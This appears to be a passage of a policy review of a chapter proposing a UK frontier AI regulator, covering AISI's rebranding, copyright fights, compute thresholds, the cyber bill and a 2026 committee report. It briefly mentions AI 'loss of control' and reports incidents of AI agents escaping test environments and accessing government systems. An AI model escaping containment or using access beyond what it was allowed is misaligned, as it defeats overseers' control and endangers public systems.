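Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute would keep studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

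But the UK government also announced that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although bias had been part of its remit. Its founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy among the likely subjects of its early evaluations. The institute then recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts. It also invited grant applications on such subjects, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament on 24 February that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". His account left out the institute's earlier remit on bias, and the chapter largely accepts it.

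The cut was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Bias was one topic within one of AISI's four areas of evaluation, and its researchers continued to study another topic in that area, how well chatbots can persuade people. Meyer thought the institute also appeared to have stopped focusing on AI escaping human control, which the announcement had not mentioned. Kyle corrected that impression ten days later. He cited the warning in Bengio's 2025 safety report that risks might come from the models themselves, and called the institute "critical" to dealing with those risks. The chapter is right that the objective survived in this respect.

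Birtwistle was still "deeply concerned" about bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including one that funded technical remedies for discrimination. He did not say that any of them would test frontier models. The Equality Act still protected people from biased decisions by employers and banks, but Britain stood to lose evidence about the models behind those decisions.

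Other critics disagreed about what AISI should have become. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's closer ties with the defence ministry's scientists, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) complained that AISI still focused too much on risk, and proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology.

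The evidence that American politics motivated the renaming is mostly timing. Vance had said in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Ritchie and colleagues quote a conservative policy expert, later a Trump aide, who called the term "radioactive in some very conservative circles". The Americans renamed their own safety institute in June 2025, nearly four months after Kyle renamed the British one, but the paper describes the American change first, which makes it look as if Britain followed. Kyle may well have been anticipating Washington's preferences, but he told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

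### Copyright and the "comprehensive" bill

Parliament spent much of early 2025 arguing about AI developers' duties under copyright law. Labour had proposed letting companies copy works to train models unless the owners opted out, in return for more openness about training data. The EU has a similar exemption, but it also restricts the sale of models trained abroad in breach of its copyright rules. Britain has no such restriction, so a developer can train a model in a country that allows the copying and then sell it in Britain.

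Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, tried to close this gap by amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Ritchie and colleagues describe her amendment as requiring every AI model marketed in Britain to comply with British copyright law, even during training. That resembles the version the Lords passed in January. In May and June, peers sought a milder duty on developers to disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for it several times, but the Commons rejected it each time and the peers finally gave way. Ministers said they would not settle one part of the question before they had finished consulting on all of it. Ritchie and colleagues consider disclosure easy for developers and likely to be an important part of any solution.

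The bill became law on 19 June 2025. It obliged ministers to report on copyright and AI, and made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. With the deepfake offence, Labour had legislated within a year for the half of its manifesto sentence that concerned a use of AI.

Courea and Stacey reported on 7 June that the half about development would be delayed by at least a year, because Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright in the next session of Parliament. Labour's original short bill would have affected a few companies and dealt mainly with testing. Its replacement would also have to settle a dispute between AI developers and the creative industries that Sunak's government had failed to resolve even with a voluntary code.

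## The regulator the authors propose and the dispute over a frontier AI law, 2025 to 2026

Ritchie and colleagues' proposal is closer to Labour's original short bill than to the "comprehensive" one that replaced it. The regulator they propose would supervise only the companies that build frontier AI, and other laws would cover issues such as copyright and deepfakes.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman admitted that the evidence of danger was new. Studies suggested that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could slightly help a layperson carry out a biological attack but could not help an expert. By 2025 OpenAI rated its newer models o1 and o3 as "medium" risk, which under its own scheme meant they could meaningfully help experts create a known chemical, biological or nuclear threat. The authors expected AI to advance at least as much again before Parliament could pass a bill, so they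 wanted a law flexible enough to cover models that did not exist yet.

### Which models the law would cover

The law would cover models based on their training compute, at least at first, because that is probably the simplest measure. The authors offer two possible thresholds. One would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The other would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time, so this threshold would rise as the industry built bigger models.

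Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The moving threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, so only the moving rule would cover a rival's model of 8 × 10^25. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest model would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP after roughly 20 months, and the moving threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. Only the fixed rule would then cover a model of 2 × 10^26, which both rules covered at the start.

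That model would be as dangerous as before. A moving line makes sense if defenders get better tools in the meantime, as they might against hackers. It makes less sense for biological weapons, where better software may not help much. A fixed line, however, catches more and more companies as computing gets cheaper.

The fixed figure of 10^26 was probably out of date when the authors published it. They say no released model had used that much compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used four to five times as much on Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count of the models above the threshold depends on estimates like this one. A regulator would need companies to report their training compute, as ministers had suggested in 2023, before it could reliably list the companies it regulated.

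Ritchie and his co-authors expect the regulator to adjust the compute threshold and add other measures, such as a model's training data, number of users and any dangerous abilities. They also note that some newer models improve their answers by using more compute when responding, which training compute does not include. Abilities are a better guide to danger than compute, but somebody has to test for them, whereas a company can estimate its compute before training starts. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine than for judging which are dangerous.

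### Three duties

The authors would put three obligations on companies above the line:

- **Safety:** a company must not impose intolerable risks on society when it develops or deploys a model.
- **Cybersecurity:** it must take measures to stop anyone stealing the model.
- **Transparency:** it must give relevant information to regulators, to businesses that build on the model and to users.

This is principles-based regulation, in which the law sets the required result and companies choose how to achieve it. To prevent theft of its model, for example, one developer might keep it on computers with no internet connection, while another might give only a few employees access. The regulator would judge whether each precaution was good enough.

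The safety duty is harder to apply because the authors do not define an intolerable risk or say who would. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets its own limit. If the law kept that arrangement, the regulator could punish a company for breaking its commitments but could do little about a company whose commitments were too weak. If the regulator set the limit, it would have to estimate risks such as the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

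### Should AISI be the regulator?

An independent regulator would enforce these duties, with its own expertise and the power to supervise companies and act against them. AISI is the obvious candidate, since it already has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But some researchers think companies would cooperate less freely with AISI if it could also punish them. Ritchie and colleagues add that this argument may be stronger if the Trump administration regards foreign rules on American models as overreach.

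They tentatively suggest keeping AISI separate from the regulator but having it provide expertise. Their model is the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber-attacks without regulating them. Even if separate, AISI would have to share some information with the regulator, so a company that feared the regulator might be careful about what it told AISI.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a similar arrangement. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), companies would have to give both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. An expert body can therefore receive compulsory reports and leave enforcement to another organisation, although reporting an incident is less demanding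 for a company than handing over an unreleased model.

### The objections

Critics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng say that governments should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. The authors reply that governments regulate both in other industries. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet safety standards, the airline has to maintain the aircraft, and the pilot has to fly it competently.

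The reply shows that a government need not choose between the two kinds of regulation. But its comparison with medicines is a poor guide to how a frontier regulator would work, because drug companies test a medicine against a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has no particular use. The authors' comparison with banks is closer. If most businesses come to rely on a few models, one fault could affect them all at once, and governments supervise the largest banks for a similar reason.

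The authors take more seriously the economic objection that if frontier AI matters so much to growth, the government shouldn't burden the companies that make it. They answer that the rules can be light and that most of the gains will probably come from businesses using AI, since competition limits what developers can charge. This is persuasive as long as British businesses can get the models. A rule that led developers to withhold a model from Britain would hurt adoption and reduce those gains.

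Later research by GovAI, the authors' own organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the US, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith blames regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain its 7%. The higher EU figure suggests that a similar law might delay or prevent some releases in Britain, though companies may be less willing to skip the EU because it is a much larger market.

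That difference in size underlies the objection that companies could leave Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman concede that the EU is more likely than Britain to set rules the rest of the world follows. They would therefore base the law on what companies already do or have promised, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU's requirements. A developer that already complies with EU law would have little reason to leave Britain over the same duties.

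But like Kyle's 2024 plan to put the voluntary code into law, such a law would change little unless a company broke its promises. If Parliament required more than companies had promised, the objection would again apply in full.

### The chapter's other recommendations

On most other subjects, the authors would rather adapt existing law or prepare for harm than restrict models directly. For AI tools that help design proteins or viruses, they suggest starting with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines, backed by stricter controls on mail-order DNA and better detection of new diseases. They want general principles on who is liable when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaks the law, and they would update discrimination law to cover decisions by algorithms. They would also study whether compulsory watermarks on realistic AI images are practical, and have the government attach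 proof of origin to its own documents. On jobs, they oppose halting automation and would instead track its effects and rethink taxes, benefits and help for displaced workers. Ritchie later returned to this subject in *The Fiscal Challenge of Advanced AI*.

### A new government and the cyber bill

Starmer's government never introduced a frontier AI bill. By July 2026 Andy Burnham had become prime minister and was disbanding the technology department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now made statements to Parliament from the Cabinet Office. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) describes peers pressing the new government to explain its strategy and funding for AI and science.

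In September, peers asked for emergency powers, such as an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

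The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supported the chapter's main argument on different grounds. Ritchie and colleagues are mostly concerned with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, while the committee studied discrimination, privacy and redress. The committee complained that developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that used their systems, even though those businesses were often worse placed to prevent harm.

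On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, much as Sunak had said three years earlier. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers were considering how the cyber bill could cover AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also asked developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Sixteen companies had promised this in Seoul, but it was still not a legal requirement in October 2026.

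A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand AI cyber security incidents and stop them from happening again. Ministers would settle the details later through secondary legislation (rules they make under powers in an Act) and would consult industry.

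Smith reads the clause much more broadly. She says the government could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. But she describes a limited route to these powers, in which a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

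On that reading, the clause would place duties on a developer because an essential service depended on its model, regardless of how much compute had gone into it. The regulator proposed in the chapter would consider compute first and customers later, if at all. It could therefore supervise a company that kept its most powerful model for its own staff, whereas the clause probably would not cover that company.

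Smith also objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny. This is a fair complaint about a broad power whose details would come later. It also applies in part to the chapter's proposal, because a regulator that can adapt its rules as AI changes will make many decisions that Parliament did not foresee.

But the bill's history shows why the authors want that flexibility. It had been in development for more than five years, Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, and a Lords committee still thought its security standards too weak. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. At the end of that month the bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December.

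### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, while the bill was still before Parliament, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which gave a much longer list of what was missing. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would let AISI see new models before release, disclose incidents or act when AISI disagreed with them about safety.

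The committee identified ten gaps. The chapter's proposal, written more than a year earlier, would deal with some of them:

| Gap | What the chapter proposes |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | A ban on "intolerable" risks, without a definition |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | General supervisory powers for the regulator |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Nothing specific |
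| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A safety duty that covers development as well as deployment |
| No required evidence of safety before release | Nothing specific |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Nothing specific, though the transparency duty could include it |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | "Enforcement actions", without saying which |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Possible access limits, but only for biological design tools |
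| Poor liability and redress | Clearer liability for AI agents and discrimination |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The entries are blank partly because the authors propose a law based on principles, which leaves such details to the regulator. But access to models and the power to stop a release are too important to leave unstated. The authors do not say whether they want a regulator that can prevent a dangerous release or a much weaker one that can only fine the company afterwards.

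The committee also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the chapter's safety duty. It proposed combining this with targeted rules for known risks, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It thought each of these measures was too limited to work alone.

On growth, the committee relied on an argument that Ritchie and his co-authors had illustrated with Three Mile Island. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but warned that people would not adopt technology they did not trust. Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and accessed government systems had already damaged that trust. The argument is plausible, but the OECD figures estimate how much AI might add to productivity, not how much of that gain regulation would secure.

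### The rejection of a testing law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a central part of the committee's case on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had recently called for testing before release to become the norm.

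Reynolds was repeating the objection about Britain's small market. The chapter's answer works fairly well for the three duties, which follow existing promises and EU rules. It is weaker for compulsory testing by a British body, because developers would have to do what they now do for AISI voluntarily. They might also have to consider the US government's view of such testing.

Constantin reports that officials feared even a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models. The authors suggested a separate regulator partly to protect AISI's relations with companies. But separating the two bodies will not protect that access if developers or the US government treat them as one British system.

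Losing it would be serious. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and attackers abroad could use such tools against Britain even if OpenAI did not sell them there. If a British law drove OpenAI away, the country would face the same danger with less warning.

But the voluntary arrangement was not secure either. In October Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If keeping this access took weeks of diplomacy, companies or the US government could presumably withdraw it even without a British law. Reynolds is right that a law might endanger AISI's access, but without one Britain has no legal remedy if it ends.

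Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, and the EU already sets such terms for a larger market. A rule tied to sales would be easiest to enforce against companies that wanted British customers. It would be least effective for models that their developers had not released or that anyone could download from abroad.

Finally, the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when the country holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. If the main AI powers required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by leaving Britain. The convention would need the support of both the United States and China. A British-led summit last obtained that support at Bletchley Park in 2023, for a non-binding declaration.
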